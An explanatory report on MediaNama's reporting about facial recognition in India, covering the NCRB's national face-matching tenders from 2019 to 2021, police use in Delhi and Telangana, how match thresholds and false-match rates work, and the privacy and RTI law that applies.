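# MediaNama's reporting on facial recognition and AI surveillance in India

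## MediaNama, face matching and the Indian law that applies

MediaNama is an Indian news site that covers technology policy. The journalist Nikhil Pahwa founded it in 2008 and still edits it. Since 2019 it has followed the spread of facial recognition in India. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists. Some of its coverage concerns the National Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS), a police face-matching system. The National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), an agency of the Ministry of Home Affairs, invited bids for AFRS in 2019. Police in Delhi, Hyderabad and other cities have meanwhile used their own systems, and the DigiYatra scheme lets air passengers pass airport checkpoints with a face scan.

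### The publication and its founder

Welsh (2015), in *Are you a Western news company looking to expand to India?*, quotes Pahwa calling MediaNama "fairly opinionated" and stressing that it works from documents and data. He also told her that it aims for profit, not scale. A speaker biography on Publishing Next's website describes MediaNama's readers as industry decision makers, policy specialists, entrepreneurs and investors. Evidence on MediaNama's income is thin. *Advertise on MediaNama and Reach India's Most Influential Tech Policy Decision Makers* is a sales page by SmartAds, an agency that books advertising on the site. It lists banner adverts, labelled sponsored posts, and sponsorship of newsletters, topics and events. SmartAds has an obvious interest in flattering the readership, but it names Paytm, Flipkart, Intel and Qualcomm as past advertisers, so at least some of MediaNama's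 income has come from the industry it covers.

Much of the reporting on facial recognition starts from procurement documents. For example, *Biometrics tenders issued in India for railway station security, govt employee management*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, relays MediaNama's account of a tender for Bangalore City's railway, worth just over 45 million rupees (about US$604,000). The tender called for software on the station cameras that would scan up to 100 faces a second against watchlists from the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), which links the records of India's police stations.

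MediaNama's reporters also attend bidders' meetings or obtain accounts of them. Biometric Update's *Biometric facial recognition contracts from Indian government for police and railways* draws on MediaNama for what officials told prospective AFRS suppliers and what companies such as Idemia, Thales and NEC asked. Other outlets cover the same subject, and it was The Quint that attended the two-hour meeting at NCRB headquarters in July 2019, according to its article *Face Recognition Tender Extended Five Times; NCRB Won’t Say Why*. MediaNama's staff also question vendors directly and file requests for official information under India's Right to Information (RTI) Act, 2005.

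Pahwa is a campaigner as well as an editor. In 2015 he took a sabbatical from MediaNama to campaign for net neutrality, the principle that internet carriers should treat all traffic alike. Pahwa (2025), in *Nikhil Pahwa CV 2025 Website*, reports that over 2 million people took part in that campaign and lists a 2017 push to reform Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. He co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group in New Delhi, and chaired it from 2016 to 2018. IFF files many of the RTI requests on facial recognition that MediaNama and other news outlets report on.

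He had left the IFF post before the AFRS tender appeared, so he was not running both bodies while one reported on the other's work, but they still share an outlook. Readers can rely on a tender clause or a signed RTI reply whoever publishes it, but the people choosing which documents to pursue and how to describe them have taken a side on privacy. When MediaNama writes up a reply that IFF obtained, the reply and the article count as a single piece of evidence.

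### How face matching works

Face-matching software first uses a detector to find the face in an image, mark points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotate and scale the cropped face so that every face sits in the same position. A neural network then converts the crop into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on very large sets of labelled photographs until two pictures of one person produce nearly the same list and pictures of different people produce very different lists. The individual numbers don't correspond to features such as nose length or eye colour, and the list is useful only as a whole.

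Next comes the comparison of two templates, *a* and *b*. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, treated as arrows in a space of several hundred dimensions:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. Identical templates give 1. Vendors often convert the result to their own scale, such as 0 to 100, so a score of 85 may indicate different degrees of similarity in different products.

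The probability that the two faces belong to one person depends on this similarity score, but also on how many people the software searched and whether the right person is in the database. Delhi Police treat results above 80% similarity as positive, but a score of 80% does not mean there is an 80% chance that the match is correct.

Someone has to choose the threshold, the similarity score above which a system or its user treats two faces as a match. Scores for two photographs of the same person overlap with scores for photographs of different people, especially when one picture is a blurred camera still or is years older than the other, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between different people but makes the system miss more of the people it should find.

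The consequences of each error depend on the task. In verification, or one-to-one matching, the software checks whether a face matches the one person it is claimed to be, as when a border gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. If it misses a match there, the traveller usually has a short wait while a person checks. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the software compares a face with a whole database to find who it may be. Police do this with stills from cameras, and a false match can put the wrong person under investigation. The chance of a false match also rises with the number of faces compared.

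### Two invented examples

The figures below are invented, and describe no real system.

Take a police force that searches one face against 10 million stored ones, with software whose false match rate is 1 in a million per comparison. In a one-to-one check, that software would wrongly accept one impostor in a million, which is excellent. In the search it makes 10 million comparisons:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false matches

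If the person in the picture is not in the database, all ten candidates are false matches. If he is there and the software finds him, an officer sees eleven faces, ten of them other people who were selected because they resemble him. Reducing this to one false match in every ten searches would require a false match rate of 1 in 100 million. The calculation also assumes that errors fall evenly across the database, which is not true for twins and close relatives, and a rate measured on sharp portraits will not apply to poor camera stills.

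In a hypothetical example, live cameras scan a crowd of 50,000 that contains 100 wanted people. The system catches 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else.

- Right alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Wrong alerts: 49,900 × 0.005 = 249.5, or about 250
- Share of alerts that are right: 90 / 339.5, or about 27%

The system wrongly flags only one innocent face in 200, but wanted people are so rare that nearly three of every four people officers stop are the wrong person. If the same crowd had only 10 wanted people, there would be 9 correct alerts and still 250 wrong ones, so only about 3.5% of alerts would be correct.

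A higher threshold reduces wrong alerts but misses more wanted people. If it lowered the false flag rate to 0.1% and the catch rate to 80%, the system would produce 80 correct alerts and about 50 wrong ones. About 62% of alerts would then be correct, but the system would miss 20 wanted people instead of 10. Wrong alerts also increase with the number of faces scanned. The 100 faces a second in the Bangalore tender come to 360,000 an hour at full load, so a false flag rate of 0.5% would produce 1,800 wrong alerts every hour.

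An outsider cannot judge a facial recognition system from its accuracy percentage alone. They also need to know the threshold, the error rates at that threshold, the size of the database and the number of wanted people in view. These figures are worth looking for in a tender or an RTI reply.

### Privacy and data protection law

In August 2017, nine judges of India's Supreme Court held unanimously in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India* that the constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The case grew out of a challenge to Aadhaar. The right has limits, and the judgment set tests that a state intrusion must pass. The test of legality requires a law that authorises the intrusion, so an official's decision alone is not enough. The state must have a legitimate aim, and the measure must be proportionate, which means it must be rationally connected to the aim and intrude no more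 than the aim needs.

The harder questions about police facial recognition are which statute lets police check the faces of passers-by against a database, and whether scanning everyone is a proportionate way to find a few people. Hardly anyone disputes the aim of finding a missing child or a murder suspect. Error rates affect proportionality, because a system that produces three wrong alerts for each right one burdens more people for every suspect it finds than a more accurate system would.

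Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, a general privacy law, in August 2023. The Act gives people rights over their digital personal data and places duties of notice, consent and security on "data fiduciaries", the bodies that decide why and how to process the data. It covers stored face images that identify someone.

The Act leaves the state considerable freedom to process personal data. Section 7 lets government bodies do so without consent when they perform a function under a law. Section 17 lifts most of the duties and rights when data is processed to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. It also lets the central government exempt whole agencies from the Act by notification, on grounds that include state security and public order. *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) discusses the conflict between state processing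 without consent and the proportionality that *Puttaswamy* requires. An agency exempted from the Act is still bound by the constitution, so the three tests still apply. But a person who relies on them has to go to court, rather than to the regulator that would otherwise be available under the Act.

Most of the regulator's powers are not yet in force in December 2026, because the government is starting the Act in stages. The Act's rules came out in November 2025, and a second stage began on 13 November 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that this stage covers only the registration of consent managers, companies through which people will be able to give and withdraw consent in one place. The rights of individuals, the duties of data fiduciaries and the regulator's inquiry and penalty process start on 13 May 2027, according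 to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026).

That regulator, the Data Protection Board, has no members yet. The IT ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, but an official told Hindustan Times that the appointments were still not final on 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Until May 2027, section 43A of the older Information Technology Act, 2000, makes companies liable for negligently handling sensitive data, including biometrics, but it does not cover police forces.

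The new Act may also make reporting on surveillance harder. In October 2026 the Digital News Publishers Association, which has 21 member publishers, challenged the Act in the Supreme Court. Roy and Chatterjee (2026), in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, report the publishers' complaint that the Act has no exemption for journalism, so reporters could have to notify the people they write about, get their consent and erase their data. The petition also challenges section 36, which lets the central government demand information from any data fiduciary, including private bodies that hold face data. The publishers object that the section requires no judicial oversight, test of necessity or notice to the person concerned.

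### How an RTI request works

The RTI Act has been the main legal tool for getting facts about police systems. A citizen writes to the information officer of a public authority, who has 30 days to answer. If the officer refuses or doesn't reply, the requester can appeal to a more senior officer in the same body, and then to an information commission. The Central Information Commission hears cases about central bodies and Delhi Police, while state commissions hear those about forces such as Telangana's.

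In *RTI to NCRB on AFRS*, Jain, writing as policy counsel at IFF, asked the NCRB for the status of the tender, the tender documents and a list of bidders, and asked whether the bureau had carried out a privacy impact assessment.

Delay is the main weakness. In the Central Information Commission's *Yogesh Mahajan vs Supreme Court Of India* (2026), a man asked the Supreme Court's registry on 23 September 2024 how many grievances it had received each year. The registry answered on the thirtieth day that it maintained no such data. His first appeal took under a month. He filed the second in March 2025, and the commission decided it at the end of September 2026, two years after he first asked. As the registry's answer illustrates, the Act also gives access only to existing records and does not oblige an authority to compile new ones. A police force that has never counted its false matches can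 truthfully reply that it has no figure.

The Act binds only a "public authority", which includes any body set up by the constitution, a statute or a government order, and any body the government owns, controls or substantially finances. Ministries, the NCRB and police forces clearly qualify. A company with mixed ownership may not, so it is debatable whether DigiYatra's operator does. The Act's definition of information includes material about a private body that a public authority can obtain under another law, so a requester can sometimes request it from the authority. *Cooperative Society Cannot Deny RTI Information To Member As 'Personal'* (Mittal, 2026) reports a similar Supreme Court ruling of 26 October 2026, that a cooperative society cannot withhold records from a member as personal if the registrar of societies can access them.

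Even a public authority may refuse a request under the RTI Act on listed grounds, including national security, trade secrets and harm to an investigation. The 2023 Act widened another of these grounds, the exemption for personal information in Section 8(1)(j). That exemption used to apply only if the information had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or if disclosing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Even then, an officer could release the information in the larger public interest. Since 13 November 2025 (some reports give the 14th), the exemption has covered simply "information which relates to personal information", in the text reproduced by the compliance firm Mynd Solution.

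The digital rights group SFLC.in (2025) warned that the change would let the government deny any request for information about individuals that counts as personal information. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw replied that information required in the public interest "would be disclosed" (Moneycontrol, 2025). The Attorney-General also advised that the Act does not dilute the RTI law, according to LexisNexis' *DPDP Act does not ‘dilute’ RTI Act, A-G says in opinion*.

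The government has a point, because section 8(2) of the RTI Act still allows an authority to release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm. But the exemption now also covers personal information about public activities, so an officer has to choose to release it. The new wording should not affect thresholds, test results and tender terms, because they describe systems, not people. It is more likely to affect the names of officials who approved a purchase and records of what happened to individuals after a match.

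The Supreme Court will decide whether the change survives. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that, at a hearing on 7 August 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether a blanket prohibition could stand or whether the law had to take "a proportionate approach", the standard *Puttaswamy* sets for surveillance. When the publishers' petition came before the same three judges on 27 October, the judges refused to suspend the 2023 Act without first hearing the government, and listed that case for 17 November.

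## The national facial recognition tender, 2019 onwards

The National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB) published its terms for the facial recognition system on its own website in mid-2019, so no RTI request was needed to see them. Its *Request For Proposal To procure National Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS)* runs to 172 pages, but the calendar of events is blank and other sources give different release dates. *We might be in the market*, Joanne D'Cunha's post for the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), dates the invitation for bids to 28 June. The Quint gives 4 July, and IFF's *NCRB's National Automated Facial Recognition System* gives both 28 June and 3 July. The bureau may have announced the tender first and released the full document some days later, but no source confirms this.

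### What the NCRB asked for

The bureau wanted a central web application, hosted at its Delhi data centre, that every police station in the country could search. It said the purpose was to identify criminals, missing people and unidentified bodies. An officer in the field would photograph a face with a phone app and get the result from the central server. The system had to handle 10 million images at first, be expandable to 50 million, and serve 2,500 users at once.

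The system would draw on images from both police and non-police sources. The bureau named passports, CCTNS, prison records, fingerprint databases, KhoyaPaya (a government portal for missing children) and "any other image database available with police/other entity". Police could also add sketches and photographs from newspapers, raids and members of the public, tagged by sex, age, scars and tattoos. The system would collect new photographs from all 36 states and union territories every 30 minutes.

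The system also had to capture faces from CCTV, raise an alert whenever one matched a "blacklist", and search recorded footage, including from private cameras. In a passage on data standards, the bureau wrote that face recognition has "reasonable accuracy under controlled conditions only", and recommended also using fingerprints or iris scans to remove duplicate records. Yet it asked bidders for software that could match one CCTV image against another, when neither would be taken under controlled conditions.

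Officials described a narrower system than the tender did. The Home Ministry said in July 2019 that police would use the system only to trace people already in CCTNS, and that it would start the next year, according to Business Insider India's *Facial recognition will be used to spot history sheeters and missing people* (2019). A ministry official told The Hindu that the main aim was to find missing children and identify unclaimed bodies. In *Automated facial recognition system* (2020), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, junior home minister G. Kishan Reddy said that AFRS "will use police records" and would not violate privacy. These assurances did not match the tender as it then stood, because passport photographs are not police records.

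### The 308 crore figure

The 308 crore (3.08 billion) rupees usually given as the price of AFRS was the budget for the second phase of CCTNS, the police records network. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Watch the Watchmen Series Part 4* (2020) gives it as the estimated budget for AFRS. But in the tender, the figure appears in a paragraph on mobile data terminals, portable devices that the bureau had proposed for each police station "in the total budget of 308 Cr in CCTNS Phase-II".

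The same paragraph probably led to a second error. Biometric Update's *India issues RFP for national biometric facial recognition system* cites MediaNama for a cost of 3.08 billion rupees "per 100,000 devices". The tender says "estimated cost / lakh per device", with no number before "lakh", which means 100,000. The bureau most likely meant to give a price in lakhs of rupees for each device and left the number out. It is unclear whether MediaNama or Biometric Update misread this, but MediaNama was at least right to connect the money with the terminals.

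Entrackr (2021), an Indian business news site, put the cost of the 2021 version at 20 crore rupees without giving a source. The figure is plausible given the deposit of 40 lakh rupees (4 million) that the bureau required from each bidder in 2019. India's General Financial Rules ordinarily set such deposits at 2% to 5% of a purchase's estimated value, which would imply a project of 8 to 20 crore. The deposit on a 308 crore project would have been at least 6 crore.

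### Deadlines and complaints

Bids were first due on 16 August 2019. The Quint lists later deadlines of 13 September, 11 October, 8 November and 3 January 2020. MediaNama then reported a move to 27 March, according to Biometric Update's *India’s NCRB extends facial recognition tender deadline for sixth time* (2020), and another to 17 July, according to Biometric Update's *National biometric facial recognition system tender delayed for eighth time*. By then the bureau had taken the tender document offline for revision. Later deadlines fell on 6 August, 27 August and 8 October 2020. The dates are a better guide than the number of extensions, which outlets count differently. The Quint gives five in its headline but lists only four.

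The bureau repeatedly cited "administrative reasons", but the bidders' complaints suggest a fuller explanation. At the meeting on 25 July 2019, which The Quint and more than 80 vendor representatives attended, companies objected to the size of the deposit and to having to show three earlier police installations, each with at least a million faces. They also asked to bid in groups of three instead of the two the tender allowed. The tender required annual turnover of 100 crore rupees in each of the previous three years. One executive told The Quint that only "the usual international big players" would qualify.

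Bidders had to score at least 70 out of 100 in a paper evaluation before they could demonstrate their software. Past experience carried 30 marks, and another 20 went to firms that had entered tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company with neither could score at most 50, however good its software. When vendors complained about the NIST requirement, the bureau's deputy director, A. Mohan Krishna, said it was meant to make systems interoperable, according to Biometric Update's *Agency criticized for blocking Indian firms*.

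### IFF's notice and the 2009 Cabinet note

IFF had meanwhile sent the bureau a legal notice demanding that it withdraw the tender. IFF's later list of its correspondence dates the notice to 18 July 2019, although D'Cunha (2019), in *NCRB finally responds to legal notice on facial recognition*, gives 18 August. IFF relied on the *Puttaswamy* tests, arguing that no statute authorised the system, that collecting faces from so many sources without people's knowledge was disproportionate, and that nothing protected people against misidentification or profiling.

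The bureau replied on 5 November. According to The Wire's *Govt Extends Bidding Deadline for Facial Recognition Project a Third Time* (2019), it said that AFRS merely "automates the existing Police procedure" of comparing suspects' photographs with stored ones. It promised not to connect the system to Aadhaar, and not to take images from public CCTV unless the footage was part of a crime scene. Business Standard, which wrote the article, asked the ministry whether it would amend the tender to reflect these promises, but the ministry did not answer. D'Cunha reports that soon after the bureau's reply, NCRB officials emailed IFF to say they wished to recall it, without saying whether a corrected version would follow.

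The bureau's reply on misidentification was weak. It cited compliance with ANSI/NIST-ITL 1-2011, a NIST standard that the bureau's own tender describes as a format for exchanging biometric data. A system can comply with that standard and still match the wrong people. The bureau gave better answers in the same letter, saying that it would buy a system only after a satisfactory test run and that investigators would have to check a match against other facts.

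The bureau cited as its legal basis the Cabinet's 2009 approval of CCTNS, which was based on a note that already envisaged automated face recognition. A Cabinet note is a paper that a ministry submits to ministers for a decision. Their approval can commit the government to a project and its funding, but Parliament does not debate or pass the note, and the note gives citizens no enforceable rights. IFF's rejoinder called it "a record of proceedings". Vidushi Marda, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2020, also argued that the note is a procedural document and cannot meet the requirement of a law. Marda later helped IFF with its second notice, so the two sources are not wholly independent. MediaNama pointed out that the approval came years before the Supreme Court confirmed the right to privacy, according to Biometric Update's *Bids for India’s national biometric facial recognition system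 pushed back*.

The critics have the stronger argument. The claim that AFRS only speeds up existing police work is somewhat convincing when police compare a suspect with mugshots. It is much less convincing for passport photographs, which people gave the government for another purpose, or for scanning everyone who walks past a camera. Parliament has since supplied part of the missing legal basis. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022, lets police take photographs and other measurements of people they arrest, and requires the NCRB to keep the records for 75 years. The Act does not mention face matching and does not cover passport holders or passers-by.

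### The June 2020 revision

On 22 June 2020 the bureau cancelled the first tender and issued a new one, which stated that the project would not install cameras, "nor will it connect to any existing CCTV camera anywhere". According to Biometric Update's *Requirements for India’s national law enforcement face biometrics system updated* (2020), which drew on The Economic Times, the bureau also dropped the requirement to capture faces from a CCTV feed and raise alerts, and the reference to collecting pictures from newspapers and raids.

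This was a real change, since live watchlist alerts are the most intrusive use of the technology. But CCTV images could still reach the system. *IFF's Legal Notice to the NCRB on the Revised RFP*, from the Internet Freedom Foundation, notes that the bureau had added "Scene of Crime images/videos" as a source. IFF considered this at odds with the promise about cameras. Strictly, the two are compatible, because police could upload recordings without scanning a live feed. If police treated a protest as the scene of a crime, they could run the face of anyone in the footage through the system.

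The bureau also replaced its list of named databases with the phrase "dynamic police databases", which it did not define. Read narrowly, the phrase excludes passports and makes the tender consistent with what the minister had told Parliament. It can also be read to cover any collection of images police can obtain, which would leave the public without a list to check against. IFF took this broader reading and warned that the system's uses could expand without limit. It also objected to the removal of the international technical standards included in the first version.

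The bureau also added "N:N" search, again without explanation. The term usually means comparing every face in one set with every face in another. If police ran 1,000 faces from a crowd video against 10 million stored images, the software would make 10 billion comparisons, each with a small chance of a false match. MediaNama noticed other additions, including searches by biographical details and physical characteristics, and a requirement to work with state systems such as police apps.

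The bureau eased the terms for Indian bidders by halving the turnover requirement to 50 crore rupees and exempting start-ups that the government's industry department recognises. It still required three earlier installations and at least one entry in NIST's vendor test since 2016.

In its second notice, dated 15 July 2020, IFF repeated its argument about legality and added that the system could not be necessary for solving crime because no facial recognition is completely accurate. This standard is too strict, because witnesses and informers also make mistakes and police still need them. IFF objected more convincingly that the tender created no independent body to check how police used the system.

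### The July 2020 bidder meeting and the accuracy rules

MediaNama's most detailed reporting on the tender covers the next meeting with bidders, which the bureau had scheduled for 13 July. Biometric Update's summary of that reporting lists the state-owned company Becil and the foreign suppliers Idemia, Tech5, Thales, AnyVision and NEC among those asking questions, but does not match each question to a firm. Officials announced that single companies and joint ventures could bid but consortiums could not, which threatened to exclude the Indian vendor Vara Technology and the consultancy EY. The first tender had allowed two firms to bid together. Sanjay Mathur, the joint director for CCTNS, told the companies they could submit a query, but said the Home Ministry had made the decision with advice from its financial division.

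The officials also said they expected about 80,000 users in 16,000 police stations and 7,000 other offices, and a database of 15 million photographs, 50% more than the initial capacity in the 2019 tender. Bidders asked how good those photographs were. Some objected to NIST's tests because certain Indian companies had not taken part, while another wanted the bureau to count only recent results.

MediaNama then obtained the bureau's written answers to 333 questions and requests for clarification from 20 vendors. Biometric Update's *Biometric accuracy with masks added as criteria* summarises the answers. The software had to place the right person among the top two results for a frontal photograph, and among the top ten in nine cases out of ten for faces at an angle. Bidders would also have to show how well their software recognised people in masks. NIST had found that algorithms without special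 training tended to struggle with this.

These rules measure how often the software finds someone who is in the database. They do not limit how many innocent people it offers when the person is absent. The 2019 tender had the same gap. For still photographs, its formula gave each search up to three marks:

- accuracy marks = 7/10 × (3 / position of the right face in the results)
- speed marks = 3/10 × (3 − (seconds taken − 1))

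Bidders earned 2.1 marks for ranking the correct face first, 1.05 for ranking it second and 0.7 for ranking it third. They earned 0.9 for returning an answer in one second. They lost no marks for a wrong face unless it pushed the correct one down the list. The bureau also planned to test on one million photographs, a tenth of the system's starting capacity, so each search in real use would include about ten times as many lookalikes.

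Entrackr reports that Innefu Labs, a Delhi firm that supplies the city's police, first proposed the mask requirement to the government. Innefu had told MediaNama that it might bid for AFRS, according to Biometric Update's *Project Panoptic launches as facial recognition use by Delhi police expands*. Suppliers often suggest specifications, and masks were an obvious problem in 2020, but the bureau seems to have taken advice on the tender's requirements from a potential bidder.

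It is not entirely clear who first uncovered these exchanges. Entrackr's reporter claims to have been the first to report, in September 2020, details of an internal meeting between the bureau and interested companies, including questions about using the system on children. The article does not name the outlet that published that report. MediaNama is a plausible candidate because it obtained the vendors' questions after the August extension. However, it had already covered the July meeting before then, and no source shows that the two accounts are about the same event.

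### The 2021 tender and what followed

The bureau issued a third version in 2021. It again asked for a system that would hold more than 10 million images and link to CCTNS but not connect to cameras. The software also had to recognise faces behind masks and after plastic surgery. Biometric Update's *India’s new law enforcement face biometrics RFP*, citing Entrackr, lists social media accounts, passport photographs and newspapers among the sources of faces. If that is right, the bureau had brought back some of the material it dropped in 2020.

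An unnamed official told Entrackr that the new conditions favoured Indian companies, but most of the examples in the article were older conditions. The 50 crore turnover rule and the exemption for start-ups dated from June 2020, and the 2019 tender had already kept agents and licensees of foreign firms out of joint bids.

Parliament learned little more when a member asked in July 2021 which central agencies used facial recognition or proposed to. The reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), mentions only a school examination board that uses one-to-one face matching before releasing students' marksheets. It leaves out AFRS, although the Home Ministry had told the upper house 16 months earlier that it had approved the system.

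As of December 2026, no announcement of a winning bidder, a signed contract or a launch has surfaced from the NCRB, Parliament or the press. The bureau may still have bought a system, since it has seldom explained its decisions in public. ThePrint's *Facial recognition system part of safe city project for Delhi* shows that a Home Ministry answer from August 2025 concerned cameras in the capital, not the national project. The 2019 timetable allowed 30 weeks from contract to launch.

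## Police use in Delhi, Hyderabad and elsewhere, 2018 to 2026

Delhi Police had face-matching software a year before the NCRB published its first tender. The force's system has the same name as the national project, the Automated Facial Recognition System, but is separate from it. By the time the NCRB issued its second tender in June 2020, Delhi officers had run their software on a rally crowd and on images from riots.

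### From missing children to riot cases

Police bought the software in 2018 to find lost children, while the Delhi High Court was hearing *Sadhan Haldar v NCT of Delhi*, a case about missing children. They told the court that year that the software's success rate was 2%. The rate could be this low because the software missed children whose photographs were in the database, or because the database had no photograph of most of the missing children. The figure does not measure how often the software picked out the wrong child.

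The next year police began using the software on crowds. According to The Star's *Police use face recognition software as India protests intensify* (2019), which relays The Indian Express, they first used it at a political rally on 22 December 2019, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi defended a new citizenship law. They also began adding footage of protests against the law, to filter out "habitual protesters" and "rowdy elements". The Express relied on unnamed sources, but a police spokesman then defended the use of the technology in Eastern Eye's *Use of facial recognition in Delhi rally sparks privacy fears*, citing "credible intelligence inputs about possible disruptions" and denying that religious or racial profiling played any part in building the datasets.

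Accounts of those datasets conflict. The News Minute's *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance network and why it’s under scrutiny* reports that the Express found three in 2019. One held more than 150,000 "history-sheeters", people on whom police keep a running criminal file, and another held 2,000 terror suspects. The third, of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", came from protest footage. But Rajan Bhagat, a deputy commissioner at the force's Crime Records Office, said police had no data on protesters and did not plan to store any, according to The News International's *India’s use of facial recognition tech during protests causes stir*. Police may have deleted the third dataset by then, or may not have counted the people in it as protesters.

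After the riots in north-east Delhi in February 2020, home minister Amit Shah told the upper house of Parliament that facial recognition had identified more than 1,900 people involved. Biometric Update's *Minister says more than 1,900 Delhi rioters identified by facial biometrics* reports that Shah said police used photographs from driving licences and voter identity cards, but not Aadhaar. The search therefore included people with no criminal record.

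The Wire later investigated the riot cases with the Pulitzer Center, a US organisation that funds journalism. One man, whom The Wire calls Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail awaiting trial. Facial recognition was central to his arrest. According to The News Minute's summary of the investigation, police relied solely on facial recognition to identify riot accused. If so, they did not get the corroboration that any match needs.

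After police used the software on videos of anti-Muslim slogans at a Delhi rally, The Hindu reported in 2021 that some officers said it could at best marginally narrow down suspects. Their assessment is difficult to reconcile with 1,900 identifications.

### The officers' app

MediaNama reported in November 2020 that officers on foot patrol also had face search on their phones, through an app called e-beat book. According to Biometric Update's account of the report, Mobineers Info Systems developed the app for 20 million rupees (about US$270,000), and Innefu Labs supplied the face matching. The rollout began in August 2020 and had reached all 15 police districts, with 7,500 to 8,000 users.

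A Mobineers representative said officers had used the face search almost 5,000 times and resolved 8 to 10 cases with it. That is roughly one case per 500 to 600 searches, and less than one search per user. An officer who photographs someone with no police record should get no match, so the low yield doesn't prove that the matching was poor. The company's figures leave out how many searches pointed to the wrong person, which would be more useful for judging the app. The match threshold was "around 80" percent.

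Delhi Police were also testing face search for patrol vehicles, where the 4G connection was often too slow for matching. A police representative said officers immediately deleted photographs of people who were not suspects.

### Refusals, and the 80% rule

IFF had asked Delhi Police whether they had used facial recognition in investigations, whether it had led to arrests, how accurate it was and which databases the force held. MediaNama (2020) reported on 3 December that the force had refused to answer any of these questions, citing the RTI Act's exemption for commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property. Innefu's algorithm may well contain trade secrets, but whether its use led to arrests is not a trade secret, and Shah had already told Parliament that police used the software in the riot cases.

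Kolkata Police cited section 24(4), which lets a state government exempt its intelligence and security organisations, to refuse a similar request. The section still allows requests about alleged corruption and human rights violations, so IFF slightly overstated the problem when it said the refusal left no way to hold the force to account. But IFF's questions about cost, legal basis and operating procedures would not easily fit that exception.

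In July 2022 the Central Information Commission rebuked Delhi Police over their handling of IFF's requests. The next month The Indian Express (2022) reported on records IFF had obtained through two requests. Delhi Police treated a match of 80% or more as "positive", but officers could still pursue a lower score if they had other evidence. The force had used the technology to investigate the 2020 riots, the violence at the Red Fort in January 2021 and the clashes in Jahangirpuri, a Delhi neighbourhood, in April 2022. The Express wrote that the records gave information "for the first time" on how the force used matches, but MediaNama had reported the app's threshold 21 months earlier.

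The 80% is a similarity score, though the Express called it an "accuracy rate" and other outlets have repeated the phrase. Testers measure accuracy by running many searches with known answers and counting how often the software gets them right. A force could set its threshold at 80 and find that 99% of its positive matches are correct, or only 30%. Even The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*, a careful explainer, describes the software's output as "a probability or a match score", as if the two were interchangeable.

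MediaNama's December 2020 article includes an accuracy figure of 80% from Telangana. Telangana State Technology Services, a state government company, had supplied software to check voters' faces in a municipal election. It told IFF that the software recognised voters 80% of the time, and blamed poor stored photographs for the other 20%. It had found no bugs, so it had not tried to improve the rate. The figure is the share of voters recognised, so it is not comparable to Delhi's 80%, which is a point on a vendor's scale. MediaNama had earlier reported a plan to use the same company's system for remote voting in Hyderabad. Officials first changed the plan to use an Aadhaar-based check, then abandoned it.

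The provision for lower scores considerably weakens Delhi's threshold. If officers may follow up a face that scores 65, the threshold excludes nobody and mostly affects whom they look at first.

In the Jahangirpuri case, police planned to present facial recognition images as evidence in court for the first time. Sinha reported in The Indian Express that, of the 37 people charged, police had taken more than 25 to a forensic laboratory and photographed them in the same pose as in the CCTV images. Matching the pose makes the comparison fairer, but if the software first picked out a man because he resembled the face in the footage, a second comparison will probably find the same resemblance and so add little independent evidence.

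### Hyderabad and Telangana

Telangana police officers have been able to run face searches in their phone app, TSCOP, since 2018. In May 2021, officers in Hyderabad stopped S.Q. Masood, a social activist, told him to remove his mask and photographed him. He sent the police a legal notice asking why, then challenged the state's use of facial recognition in the Telangana High Court with help from the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF).

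Police replied that the system is lawful. C.V. Anand, then Hyderabad's police commissioner, also defended it in public. The Associated Press reporter Jain (2022) calls him "a staunch defender of the department's massive surveillance capabilities" in *Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions*.

Masood had not been part of a riot or a crowd under surveillance, and police had not arrested him. Even the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, which Parliament passed a year later, would not obviously cover the photograph. The court could decide whether police may photograph someone in the street without suspecting him of anything. As of December 2026, no judgment has surfaced.

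Telangana has since expanded its system. In October 2026 its police launched a mobile facial recognition app with more than 980,000 photographs, according to Crow's Nest's *Telangana police launch facial recognition* (2026), a news digest that credits The Hans India. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, each search of that many photographs would produce about one false match.

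### The equipment at Jantar Mantar

The fullest evidence of how police scan protesters comes from Delhi in the summer of 2026. Students protesting the leak of papers for NEET-UG, the national medical entrance exam, held a 36-day sit-in at Jantar Mantar, the capital's main protest site. The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a satirical political group, led them. A march to Parliament on 20 July ended in clashes with police.

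BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* lists the equipment, drawing on an investigation by BOOM's reporting unit Decode:

- Ikshana, a command vehicle with eight cameras on a mast, which ran live facial recognition and read number plates.
- DP-Drishti, a second vehicle, which took in feeds from nearby CCTV cameras and displayed a match score as it scanned each face.
- AjnaLens smart glasses, which compared faces with more than 10,000 profiles on the officer's own phone and needed no network connection.
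- Abhigyan, an NCRB app with which officers took fingerprints from protesters and journalists they had not arrested.

The glasses flagged a match at a threshold between 60% and 80%. Most of that range is below the level that Delhi Police said in 2022 they treated as a positive match. A lower threshold lets through more false matches.

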